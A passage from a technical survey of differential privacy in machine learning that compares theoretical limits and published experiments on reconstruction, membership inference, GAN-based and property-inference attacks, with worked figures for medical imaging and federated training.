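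γ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ), with μ = √(2ρ).

This is the Gaussian trade-off curve from the previous section with κ in place of the false-positive rate. The next table compares the three limits at ρ = 1.05, which the standard conversion turns into ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| κ | From (ε, δ) alone | From ρ | From the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | over 99.9% | no limit | 93% |
| 1/10 | over 99.9% | 78% | 57% |
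| 10⁻⁶ | 0.30% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

In the previous section, the same noise held the accuracy of membership inference to 77%. The figure in the top row is higher, at 93%, because the attacker here has to tell one candidate record from another, rather than tell whether her record was included. Choosing between two candidates can be easier because replacing a record can move the sum twice as far as removing one.

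When each training step uses only a random sample of the records, there is no closed formula. Hayes and colleagues reduce the problem to comparing two distributions over lists of T numbers, one number per training step, measured in units of C. Without her record, each number is pure noise, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With her record, the mean is 1 in the steps that happen to include her, which occurs with probability q each time, and 0 in the others. They then estimate the bound by simulation:

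1. Draw a large number N of lists without her record.
2. For each list w, compute how many times more probable it would be with her record. This ratio is the product over all steps of 1 − q + q·exp((2wₜ − 1)/(2σ²)).
3. Keep the κN lists with the highest ratios. These are the outputs on which the best membership test with a false-positive rate of κ answers "member".
4. Add up their ratios and divide by N. The result estimates the test's true-positive rate, and hence γ.

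For a shortlist of ten and a million simulated lists, step 3 keeps 100,000 lists. For κ = 10⁻⁷ it would keep essentially none, so the simulation needs far more draws. Kaissis and colleagues found the estimate too noisy at the scale of ImageNet, a dataset of over a million images, and used an analytic approximation that takes about a second and a half. Both methods approximate the bound, so neither gives a strict guarantee unless someone also controls the error.

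The gain over the Rényi bound can be large. For a shortlist of ten CIFAR-10 images, Hayes and colleagues found that the Rényi bound was already useless at ε = 10. At the corresponding μ of 2, the formula of Kaissis and colleagues limits the chance of reconstruction to about 76%. Hayes and colleagues' best attack came close to their own bound.

Hayes and colleagues also varied the sampling rate over 100 training steps, adjusting the noise to keep the budget at (4, 10⁻⁵). With a shortlist of ten, the limit on reconstruction success was about 20% when each step used 1% of the records and about 35% when it used 99%. The success of their attack followed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues had noticed the same effect with batch sizes, and Kaissis and colleagues explain it. The risk to a patient on a shortlist of ten depends on the height of the membership curve at a false-positive rate of 10%.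 Two training runs with the same (ε, δ) can differ at that point, although both stay below the ceiling that the pair sets.

Kulynych and colleagues prove that the same expression also limits two other attacks. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and guesses the rest, such as a patient's HIV status. In singling out, the attacker produces a description that fits the unknown record but would rarely fit a random candidate. For both attacks, the success rate with the release is at most the height of the membership curve at the success rate without it.

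Kulynych and colleagues compare three bounds on how much the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, could raise an attacker's success in the worst case. The bound is more than 99 percentage points when computed from ε alone, 73 points with a Rényi analysis, and 52 points with the membership curve. The tighter analysis also reduces the noise needed to meet a given limit. When they trained a sentiment classifier and allowed its release to raise an attacker's chances by at most 15 points, they needed about 20% less noise than the Rényi bound required. Accuracy rose from 52%, close to chance for a classifier with two classes, to 70%.

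These figures are averages over everyone the attacker might target, so they can hide leaks about rare traits. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, an attacker who always guesses "healthy" is right 99.99% of the time. No release can raise that success rate by more than 0.01 percentage points, even one that lists everyone who has the disease. For rare traits, it is better to measure how often the attacker correctly identifies people who have the trait and how often it wrongly identifies people who don't. The inequalities for membership inference also limit these rates.

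### What protection against one attack implies about the other

Kulynych and colleagues use the membership curve to show that, whatever the prior, the attacker's gain, γ − κ, can't exceed the largest gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates of any membership test. If the best informed membership attack has a gap of 10 points, no reconstruction attack on one record can beat the attacker's prior chance by more than 10 points. For the Gaussian noise with ρ = 1.05, the largest gap is 53 points.

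By itself, this limit is too weak for records that are hard to guess. An algorithm that published our patient's complete record in 10% of its runs would respect a gap of 10 points, while raising the attacker's chance from one in a million to one in ten. Differential privacy with a small ε and a tiny δ excludes such algorithms. Kaissis and colleagues give the corresponding bound as

γ ≤ κe^ε + δ.

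With κ = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁵, δ is ten times κ, so an attacker's chance of reconstruction could rise elevenfold even at ε = 0. A project worried about reconstruction should therefore compare its δ with κ as well as with the number of records.

Protection against reconstruction implies differential privacy only if it covers some very well-informed attackers. Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who has narrowed the target down to two records, z and z′, and thinks that z′ is e^ε times as likely as z. Always guessing z′ succeeds with probability κ = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Suppose that, for every such pair of records, no attack picks the right one with probability above γ. Then the algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

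δ = max(0, (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε).

To prove this, let S be any set of possible models, and suppose the attacker guesses z if the released model is in S and z′ otherwise. Let P and P′ be the probabilities that the model is in S when the record is z and z′, respectively. The attack succeeds with probability (P + e^ε(1 − P′))/(e^ε + 1). Since this is at most γ, rearranging gives P − e^ε·P′ ≤ (e^ε + 1)γ − e^ε. This is the differential privacy condition for S, and it holds for every S because S was arbitrary.

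If seeing the model gives the attacker no advantage over always guessing z′, then γ = κ and δ is zero. At ε = 1, κ is 73.1%, and raising γ to just 74% gives a δ of 0.033, which is too large to be a useful privacy guarantee for more than a handful of patients.

Protection against attackers with vague priors doesn't imply differential privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of smokers in its training data. An attacker who knows all the other records can tell from this number whether our patient smokes, and so can always distinguish a smoker's candidate record from a non-smoker's. Publishing the number therefore isn't differentially private for any finite ε. But with the other records known, the number can take only two values, so it can at most double the attacker's chance of guessing her scan, from one in a million to two in a million. An algorithm can therefore prevent reconstruction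 without preventing membership inference. The reverse claim is common in the federated literature.

### Running a membership test over a list

Levi and Dagan show how an attacker can turn a sufficiently accurate membership test into a reconstruction attack. The attacker knows none of the training records but designs the distribution they come from. The attacker draws up a list of N candidate records, and a learner trains on n records picked at random from the list. The attacker then runs the membership test on every candidate and outputs those it identifies as members.

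The attack works under three conditions, where τ is the chance of failure that the attacker is willing to accept:

- **List size.** The list has N = n²/τ candidates. With so many, the chance that the training data contain the same candidate twice is at most τ.
- **False positives.** For each candidate that is not in the training data, the test answers "member" with probability of at most about τ²/n². Over the whole list, this adds up to about τ wrong answers.
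- **Recall.** The test finds on average at least a fraction q of the training records, where q is much larger than τ.

The attack then outputs only training records, except with probability of order τ, and on average recovers a number of records proportional to qn. For example, with n = 1,000 and τ = 1%, the list has 100 million candidates, and the test's false-positive rate must be around one in ten billion. If the test finds 30% of the members at that rate, the attacker reconstructs nearly 300 records.

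Few membership tests are that accurate, and differential privacy rules them out at moderate budgets. At ε = 8, the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ limits recall at this false-positive rate to 3 in 10 million plus δ. With a negligible δ, a recall of 30% would need an ε of at least 21.8. The attack is therefore still subject to the limits on reconstruction from a private model.

A model that leaks membership can also help an attacker reconstruct records. Control over the data distribution is a strong assumption for hospital records, but an attacker doesn't always need it. There are only a billion nine-digit numbers, so an attacker with a good enough membership test could try them all. If the candidates are instead scans from a stolen archive, the attacker already has the images and learns only which patients took part.

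An attacker cannot test every candidate when the candidates are all possible images. Levi and Dagan avoid this problem for distributions with a manageable number of categories, each with an enormous number of members, by constructing just one candidate per category. They use this method to prove a result about stochastic convex optimisation, a standard mathematical model of learning in which the error function is bowl-shaped. If a learner is accurate on every distribution while using close to the minimum number of records, and the data have enough dimensions, then there is some distribution on which an efficient attack recovers a constant fraction of the learner's training records. The result does not apply to differentially private learners, because they need more records as the number of dimensions grows.

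Tan and colleagues' claim that differential privacy protects against membership inference but not reconstruction is therefore false for a protected record at a fixed small budget. At ε = 1 with a negligible δ, an attack can rebuild the record in 10% of runs only if the attacker could have succeeded at least 3.9% of the time without the model. At ε = 8, the guarantee permits the same success rate with a prior chance of only one in 27,000. Reconstruction is then conceivable, but ε alone no longer guarantees protection against membership inference at that budget either.

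## How large a budget can grow before reconstruction works

At ρ = 10, an attacker who knows everyone else's records can tell with nearly 99% accuracy whether our bone-cancer patient was in the training data, but may still not know what her scan looks like. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues found that ρ must reach about s, the effective dimension of the data, before this attacker can rebuild the scan. If all 3,072 values in a small colour image varied independently, that would be about three thousand times the budget at which membership inference starts to work. Real images vary in far fewer directions, and the number is hard to estimate, so a safe budget for real scans is much less certain.

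Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove a limit on every attack against any algorithm with budget ρ. They also build an attack on linear regression that succeeds once ρ is well above s.

### The limit on every attack

The proof treats ρ as a cap on information:

1. Let the order α of the Rényi divergence fall to 1. The divergence then becomes the average logarithm of the factor by which the released model favours one candidate record over another. A budget of ρ keeps this average at or below ρ for every pair of candidates.
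2. Average over all the records that the attacker considers possible. The model then carries at most ρ nats of information about her record (one nat is about 1.44 bits).
3. The attacker computes a guess from the model. Computation can't add information, so the guess also carries at most ρ nats about her record.
4. An accurate guess needs a lot of information. If the squared distance between record and guess averages D, the guess must carry at least h − (s/2)·ln(2πeD/s) nats. Here h is the differential entropy of the record, which measures how spread out the attacker's prior is. The formula holds because, among all errors of a given average squared length, Gaussian errors have the highest entropy.

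Steps 3 and 4 together give a minimum for D. The result is simplest for a Gaussian prior, in which the record has s independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance v. Then h = (s/2)·ln(2πev), and the squared length of the record averages sv. Step 4 becomes (s/2)·ln(sv/D) ≤ ρ, and so

D/(sv) ≥ e^(−2ρ/s).

The left side is the relative squared error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an attacker who ignores the model and always guesses the average record. The table shows the smallest relative error any attack can achieve, with ε computed by the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵.

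| ρ | ε | s = 50 | s = 500 | s = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.96 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 168 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1,215 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

At ρ = 100, membership inference is almost certain to succeed, but an attacker who has to reconstruct 3,072 independent values still does hardly better than guessing the average, with a relative error of at least 0.94. If the records vary in only 50 directions, the theorem's lower bound on the relative error drops to 0.02. This rules out almost nothing, though an attacker may not be able to reach an error that low.

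An average relative error of 0.94 could also come from an attack that rebuilds the record perfectly in 6% of runs and learns nothing in the others. The Rényi bound on the success probability γ, from Balle and colleagues, rules this out. With a Gaussian prior, s = 3,072 and ρ = 100, it limits the probability of a relative error below one half to less than 10⁻²².

Individual details are more exposed than the whole image. A budget of 100 nats allows the model to reveal up to 144 bits about her record, while whether a scan shows a tumour is only one bit. The theorem also assumes that her record is independent of the others, which fails if the dataset includes her follow-up scans. Its ρ is defined for replacing a record, so readers may have to multiply a budget published for adding or removing a record by four before looking it up in the table.

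### An attack that works above the threshold

The attack targets linear regression, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the values in a record. The learner finds the weights that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, while limiting how much any one record can influence them. It then adds Gaussian noise once, to the final weights, and publishes the result. This is called output perturbation.

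The gradient is zero at the minimum. It is a sum with one term for each record and one for the penalty, so our patient's term cancels all the others. An informed attacker can compute the others, add them up and flip the sign to get hers. In linear regression, her term is her record multiplied by her capped prediction error, so without noise the attacker would have her scan up to scale and sign. The attacker can set the scale from the typical length of a record and try both signs, which give the image and its negative.

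The noise makes the reconstruction less accurate. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that, with enough training records and sensible settings of the penalty and the cap, the relative squared error is at most a constant times d/ρ, where d is the number of values in the record. If the records vary in only s directions and the attacker knows which ones, projecting the result onto those directions removes the noise in all the others and leaves an error of order s/ρ. This error becomes small once ρ is well above s, but the information limit keeps it large while ρ is well below s.

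Two experiments tested the attack on photographs. In the first, a model learned to tell elephants from pandas using 2,160 ImageNet images, shrunk to between 12 and 12,288 values each. At every size, the attack began to work when the budget ρ was about equal to the number of values. In the second, a model learned to tell frogs from trucks using 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each. The attacker used the known images to estimate the directions in which images vary most, and kept between 10 and 1,000 of those directions. The error depended on the ratio of ρ to the number of directions kept. With only ten directions, the error eventually stopped falling as the budget grew, because ten directions can't describe a whole photograph.

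The frog-and-truck experiment suggests that, even within one dataset, the budget at which reconstruction works depends on how sharp a picture the attacker wants. An attacker can recover a blurry picture at a small budget by keeping a few directions, but a sharp picture takes more directions and a larger budget. The exact numbers are uncertain because each point in these experiments averages only six attacks.

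The attack applies to linear models with noise added once, at the end of training. Federated training usually involves neural networks and adds noise in every round, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave attacks on noisy gradient descent to future work. The information limit is not restricted to the attack's setting, so a small ρ protects a federated model just as well. But nobody has proved that a large ρ puts a federated model in danger.

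### Earlier attacks on neural networks

In 2023, Hayes and colleagues ran informed attacks on neural networks trained with DP-SGD. They compared an attacker who sees only the final model with one who sees the noisy gradient from every step.

Balle and colleagues' model-based attack trains many copies of the model, each with a different image in the target's place, then trains another neural network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. The attack recovered images from unprotected models but failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

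The gradient-based attack subtracts the gradients of the known records from each noisy gradient and searches for an image whose gradients best match the remainder. Hayes and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. At large ε, the gradient-based attack's error was orders of magnitude lower. It started to work well at an ε between 10² and 10³ on MNIST, and between 10³ and 10⁴ on CIFAR-10.

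These ranges fit the later theory reasonably well, but each spans a factor of ten, so the agreement is weak confirmation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a ρ of 784 converts to an ε of about 970 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a ρ of 3,072 converts to an ε of about 3,450.

The gradient-based attack used no knowledge of what the image might be. Hayes and colleagues also tested an attacker with a shortlist of ten candidates. At every step, this attacker computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and measures how well it lines up with the remainder. It then guesses the candidate that lines up best across all steps. The true image's gradient lines up strongly at every step, while the others typically point in unrelated directions, so the evidence builds up quickly.

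At ε = 100, the theoretical limit on the success of the attack with a shortlist is essentially 100%, and the attack came close to its limit at every budget tested. The gradient-based attack without a shortlist still reconstructed CIFAR-10 images poorly at that budget. Both attacks had the same noise and access, so the difference comes entirely from what the attacker knew beforehand.

An ε of 100 is tempting because it lowers accuracy only a little. Hayes and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned its last layer on CIFAR-10. It reached 61.9% accuracy at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without differential privacy.

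ε alone does not determine the risk either. When Hayes and colleagues varied the sampling rate at a fixed budget of (4, 10⁻⁵), the actual attack's success rate rose from about 15% to 32%. A hospital consortium that wants to compare two training plans therefore has to compute the reconstruction limit for each, even if both have the same ε.

### Medical images at a budget of a trillion

The boldest case for large budgets comes from medical imaging. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) trained models on three datasets with ε from 1 to 10¹². RadImageNet has over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes. HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorts by whether they need immediate treatment. MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model outlines the liver and any tumours.

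They estimated the risk of reconstruction for three attackers:

- **Worst case.** The attacker has the target image and only needs to match it to what training reveals.
- **Relaxed.** The attacker doesn't have the image but has an algorithm that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and must decide which of the two has happened.
- **Realistic.** The attacker is a malicious server in federated training. It chooses the model's architecture and settings, and processes one image at a time. It knows the size of the images but nothing about their contents.

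The figures for the worst-case and relaxed attackers are theoretical upper limits, while those for the realistic attacker are measured success rates. The realistic attack counts as successful if its reconstruction scores above 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity. Performance is the Matthews correlation coefficient for the first two datasets (0% is chance and 100% is perfect) and the overlap with the true outline for the third. All budgets use δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷.

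| Dataset | ε | Performance | Worst case | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | none | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
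| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | none | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver (liver / tumour) | 1 | 42.8% / 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0% |
| | 8 | 74.7% / 3.0% | 18.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 79.1% / 5.6% | 74.2% | 27.4% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 91.2% / 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | none | 91.6% / 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ziller and colleagues conclude that even a tiny amount of noise defeats realistic reconstruction attacks with almost no loss of model performance, and that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is therefore negligent. The second conclusion is hard to dispute, but the first depends on the zeros in the last column, which apply to only one kind of attack.

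Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, analyse a closely related attack, which shows where such zeros come from. The server replaces the model with a single layer whose gradient is the input image itself. After clipping and noise, the server receives a dimmed copy of the image buried in noise. If the image has N values and the noise multiplier is σ, the expected correlation between the copy and the original is at most

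1/√(1 + Nσ²).

For an image with 1,000 values and σ = 1, this is 3.2%, and the copy looks like static. At the same noise level, an attacker with a shortlist of ten images could pick the right one up to 38.9% of the time. After ten such steps, the figures rise to 10% and 97%. A picture too noisy to be useful can therefore still contain enough information to identify the patient.

Since ρ = 1/(2σ²) for a single step, the correlation limit equals 1/√(1 + N/(2ρ)). The limit becomes substantial when ρ is around half of N, which is the threshold from Cairney-Leeming and colleagues for an attacker who knows nothing about images. The zero at ε = 10⁹ is therefore unsurprising. For HAM10000, σ was 0.02 at that budget, so a single step had a ρ of 1,250. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, has about 150,000 values. At that size, the copy's correlation with the original could be at most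 13%.

A single step with this noise has an ε of only about 1,500. The rest of the ε of a billion presumably accumulates over a very long training run. The attack barely exploits this accumulation because it evaluates each reconstruction separately. An attacker who could tell which updates came from the same image could average them to reduce the noise. With 50 updates from one image, the limit on the correlation would rise from 13% to 67%.

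In the 2023 preprint of their study, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller and colleagues write that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limits, and they warn against treating the results as permission for arbitrarily large budgets. Their attack recovered 39% of the liver scans almost perfectly at ε = 10¹⁵. They also note that some patients contributed several images to RadImageNet, so the privacy guarantee may be much weaker for a patient than for an image.

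### Attackers who know what images look like

Stronger attacks arrived within months, some from the same research group. In *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) start from the same noisy copy of the image and clean it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained on a large collection of pictures to turn noise into a plausible image step by step. The attacker works out how noisy the copy is, starts the generator at the matching step and runs it to the end, with no need to retrain it.

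The experiments used 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces, and measured the noise by μ, the clipping norm divided by the noise's standard deviation. Above μ = 20, the reconstructions were close to the originals. Between 20 and 5, they became less like the originals but kept general features such as the type of object, the colours or the person's gender. At 5 and below, they were no closer to the original than any other test image.

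For one step, ρ is μ²/2, so these two turning points correspond to a ρ of 200 and 12.5. The faces and ImageNet pictures had 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or nearly 200,000 values, so with a good image prior, reconstruction started to work at about a thousandth of the budget you would expect from the number of values alone. At ρ = 200, the noisy copy carries at most 289 bits about the picture, and the diffusion model fills in the rest from what it has learned about other pictures.

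For a single step, μ is 1/σ, so the noise levels in the medical study at the largest budgets give a μ of about 18.5 for RadImageNet, 50 for HAM10000 and 185 for MSD Liver. The last two fall in the range where the diffusion attack recovered faithful pictures, and RadImageNet is just below it. Schwethelm and colleagues didn't attack these datasets, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the zeros in the last column appear mostly because the attacker had no prior. I would not expect them to stay at zero if the attacker used a diffusion model trained on medical scans.

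The attacker's results depend heavily on the quality of the prior. Schwethelm and colleagues also tested generators trained on different datasets from the one under attack. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 did well on the very similar CIFAR-100. One trained on ImageNet did worse on faces and chest X-rays, where its output resembled the originals only at lower noise levels, but it still produced reasonable reconstructions when the noise was weak. A hospital can't assume that attackers lack a suitable generator, because public collections of X-rays exist, and the X-rays in this test came from one.

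A generator always produces a convincing picture, even from pure noise, so the attacker needs a way to tell recovered details from invented ones. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) cites experiments on trained networks in which reconstruction depended heavily on its random starting point and could yield plausible images that were never in the training data. That ambiguity gives patients some protection, but Schwethelm and colleagues reduced it by running the generator several times on the same noisy copy and keeping the features that recurred. In one example, the gender stayed the same across runs down to μ = 5, and the hair colour down to μ = 20. The similarity between runs also predicted reconstruction quality well, so an attacker could estimate that quality without the original.

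Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, use a diffusion model to reconstruct images from ordinary networks' gradients, which don't contain a ready-made copy of the image. At each generation step, the attack adjusts the image so that its gradient moves closer to the leaked one. They measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, for which higher is better. On celebrity faces, it was 41 decibels without noise, 28 with a noise variance of 10⁻⁴, 15 with 10⁻² and 9 with 10⁻¹. At 15 decibels, a typical pixel is off by nearly a fifth of the full brightness range. Seven earlier attacks scored between 6.6 and 13.9 decibels with a variance of 10⁻².

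Meng and colleagues conclude that adding noise is not enough to keep gradients private. Their results support this for weak noise, but we can learn little from them about differential privacy. The noise in their experiments isn't tied to a clipping norm, so we can't calculate ε or ρ from it. The scores on noisy gradients are also for the best image that appeared during generation, which only someone with the original could identify. At a noise variance of 10⁻², the attack's advantage over the best earlier one was only about 1 decibel, and all the reconstructions were poor.

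Together, the attacks support using budgets far below a billion. Gaussian noise that just meets ε = 32 at the medical study's δ has a μ of about 4.6, slightly below the level at which the diffusion attack stopped recovering anything. On RadImageNet, lowering ε from 10¹² to 32 reduces performance by 0.8 points, although an attacker who already holds the image could still match it up to 13% of the time. Performance drops much more on the small datasets. At ε = 20, the skin-lesion model loses 9 points, and the overlap between predicted and true liver tumour outlines falls from 30% to 6%.

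## What can be exposed without breaking the guarantee

Differential privacy doesn't protect information, however sensitive, that an attacker could learn equally well without our bone-cancer patient's record. That information may come from her nine other scans or from thousands of strangers with the same illness, even when the published ε is correct and fairly small.

### Several records from one person

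Suppose one patient contributed m of the training records, and the guarantee covers one record at a time. Removing all her records takes m steps. Apart from δ, each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so m steps change it by a factor of at most e^(mε). This is called group privacy. The δ term grows faster, because each step multiplies the δ's from earlier steps, and the total is δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ten scans at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε = 10 and a δ of about 0.13, which is a very weak guarantee.

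For Gaussian noise, ρ gives a better figure. Each clipped contribution has length at most C, so ten can move the sum by up to 10C. Since ρ depends on the square of that distance, it grows a hundredfold. For m contributions, ρ becomes m²ρ and μ becomes mμ. Noise that just meets (1, 10⁻⁵) for one scan has a μ of 0.27, which limits the accuracy of membership inference to 55%. For ten scans together, μ is 2.7 and the limit is 91%.

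This is the worst case, in which all ten contributions point the same way. If they were perpendicular, they would move the sum by only √10·C, and ρ would grow tenfold. Repeated scans of one hip probably produce similar gradients, so a hospital should plan for something near the worst case. If a hospital holds one scan from each of 300 patients, a record-level ρ of 0.01 becomes 900 for its whole dataset. Naseri and colleagues therefore consider group privacy not very practical for converting between record-level and client-level guarantees.

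### A generator that learns a victim's class

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, built an attack that exploits the gap between the two units. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In federated training, the shared model can serve as the discriminator because it already scores how much an image looks like each class.

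The attacker is an ordinary participant, and the server is honest. All participants agree beforehand on the model's architecture and the list of classes. The victim has images of classes a and b, the attacker has images of b, and the attacker wants to know what class a looks like. The attacker also claims to hold a class c. Once the shared model is reasonably accurate, they repeat these steps:

1. The victim trains on a and b and uploads the changes, as usual.
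2. The attacker downloads the shared model, makes a copy, and trains a generator to produce images that the copy classifies as a.
3. The attacker labels these fakes as class c and adds them to their own training data.
4. The attacker trains on b and c and uploads the changes.

The third step makes the attack active, because the fakes train the shared model to classify images resembling a as c. To correct this, the victim's next round of training has to strengthen the features that distinguish real images of a from the fakes, and the generator learns from those features.

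In the first experiments, the victim held handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable digits of the victim's classes, even when participants exchanged only 10% of the parameters in each epoch. Good images began to appear once the shared model was about 80% accurate, and the false labels made them visibly sharper. Another experiment used 400 photographs of 40 people, with each person's photographs held by a different honest participant. The attacker held no data, but the generator still recovered a recognisable face of the targeted person.

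Hitaj and colleagues then added noise with a scheme from 2015, in which each participant perturbs the parameters it uploads. With ε = 100 or ε = 10 per parameter, training took longer but the attack still worked. With ε = 0.01 per parameter, both the attack and the training failed. They concluded that record-level differential privacy is ineffective against the attack.

The experiments by Hitaj and colleagues are weak evidence that the attack works under a meaningful differential privacy guarantee, because their privacy budgets were very large. The digit model has roughly 100,000 parameters, so a participant who uploads all of them at ε = 10 each has a total ε of about a million per epoch by simple addition. Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that such budgets are very large, but argue that the attack would also work at a single-digit ε because it needs only a model that learns. They did not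 test this. Their argument is plausible for a class with thousands of images, because a model can learn such a class without depending much on any one image.

This is also why Hitaj and colleagues say the attack doesn't violate differential privacy. The guarantee limits what an attacker can learn about whether a particular picture X was in the training data. The generator outputs a different picture, X′, which was never in the data, and it would have produced much the same X′ from the victim's other pictures if X had been left out. Hitaj and colleagues fault the choice to protect single pictures, not differential privacy itself. They write that privacy at the level of the user or device would stop the attack, although in 2017 they did not see how to build a working system that provided it.

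With client-level privacy, D and D′ differ by the victim's whole collection. Suppose that only Alice's phone holds pictures of Alice. If her phone is left out of training, the attacker has almost no chance of obtaining a recognisable picture of her, and including it makes that chance at most e^ε times as large, plus δ. The same inequality also limits the chance that the finished model recognises Alice, so with a small privacy budget the model can't reliably learn a class that only one client holds. If thousands of clients hold pictures of horses, the model can learn what horses look like, and a generator can still draw a typical horse.

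For the digits, the attack does not seem to be reconstruction, because it produces class-typical images rather than training samples. Hitaj and colleagues show each generated digit next to the most similar training image and leave readers to compare them by eye. Almost any handwritten 3 will resemble one of several thousand others, so a close match is weak evidence of reconstruction. A better test would compare the generator with one trained on other people's 3s, which would estimate the prior success κ.

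The objection is much weaker for faces, because each class is a single person and a typical image shows what that person looks like and whether they wear glasses. Class-typical images can also reveal what a client's data is about. Hitaj and colleagues note that if a hospital's device holds only cancer patients' data, the generator will produce fictional patients who all have cancer.

### Traits of a client's whole dataset

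Naseri and colleagues measured how much client-level noise helps against a similar leak, property inference, in which the attacker looks for a trait of another participant's data that is unrelated to the model's task. In their experiment, participants trained a gender classifier on photographs of faces, and the attacker tried to infer race. Only the attacker and the target had photographs with the trait.

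The attacker computes model updates from batches of their own photographs, some with the trait and some without, and trains a second classifier to tell these updates apart. The attacker then applies this classifier to the updates they observe during training. The table gives its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the trait above one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Both guarantees use δ = 10⁻⁵.

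| Participants | AUC, no defence | AUC, record-level ε = 10.7 | AUC, client-level ε = 8.1 | Model accuracy, no defence | Model accuracy, client-level ε = 8.1 | Model accuracy, client-level ε = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 90% | 85% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 89% | 83% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 87% | 79% | 53% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 81% | 73% | 51% |

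Record-level noise can't be expected to hide a trait that many of the target's photographs share. Client-level noise could hide it in principle, but ε = 8.1 is too loose to guarantee much, and at ε = 4.7 the gender classifier did little better than guessing. Adding participants weakened the attack far more than noise did. With 30 participants the attack failed even without a defence, presumably because averaging hid the target's contribution among the others. A consortium of four hospitals is smaller than the smallest group in the table, so it should expect less of this protection.

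### Facts about people like her

Suppose the bone model shows that smokers with a certain type of tumour rarely benefit from early radiation. An insurer who knows that our patient smokes and has such a tumour can now guess how her treatment will go. The insurer could have made the same guess even if she had never visited any of the four hospitals. Differential privacy has to permit this inference, because learning such patterns is the purpose of training.

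Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much of an attacker's success comes from such patterns. They studied published synthetic tables, in which artificial rows from a generator imitate a table of real people. The attacker knows a few facts about a target, such as age, sex and education, and predicts the rest, often by training an ordinary classifier on the published rows. The study ran 14 attacks against 13 ways of preparing a table for release, including older methods that edit the real rows.

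Golob and colleagues ran the same attacks on people in the original table and on people from the same population who were not in it, to separate memorisation from general patterns. The table below shows the results for 1,000 census records, where the attacker guessed which of two income groups each person belonged to. The score gives more weight to rare answers, so always guessing the same group scores 50.

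| Method | Score on people in the data | Score on people not in the data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression (removes records with rare combinations, keeps the rest) | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model, no differential privacy) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (statistical generator, no differential privacy) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST (differentially private), ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
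| MST, ε = 10 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 1.0 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |

For the six differentially private generators in the study, the gap in attack scores between participants and non-participants ranged from −0.1 to 2.1 points, and none of these gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. Any success the attacks had came almost entirely from general patterns, so a person who had refused to take part would have been about as exposed as one who agreed. At ε = 1, the noise also blurred those patterns, which lowered the scores for both groups. This gives some extra protection but makes the table less useful.

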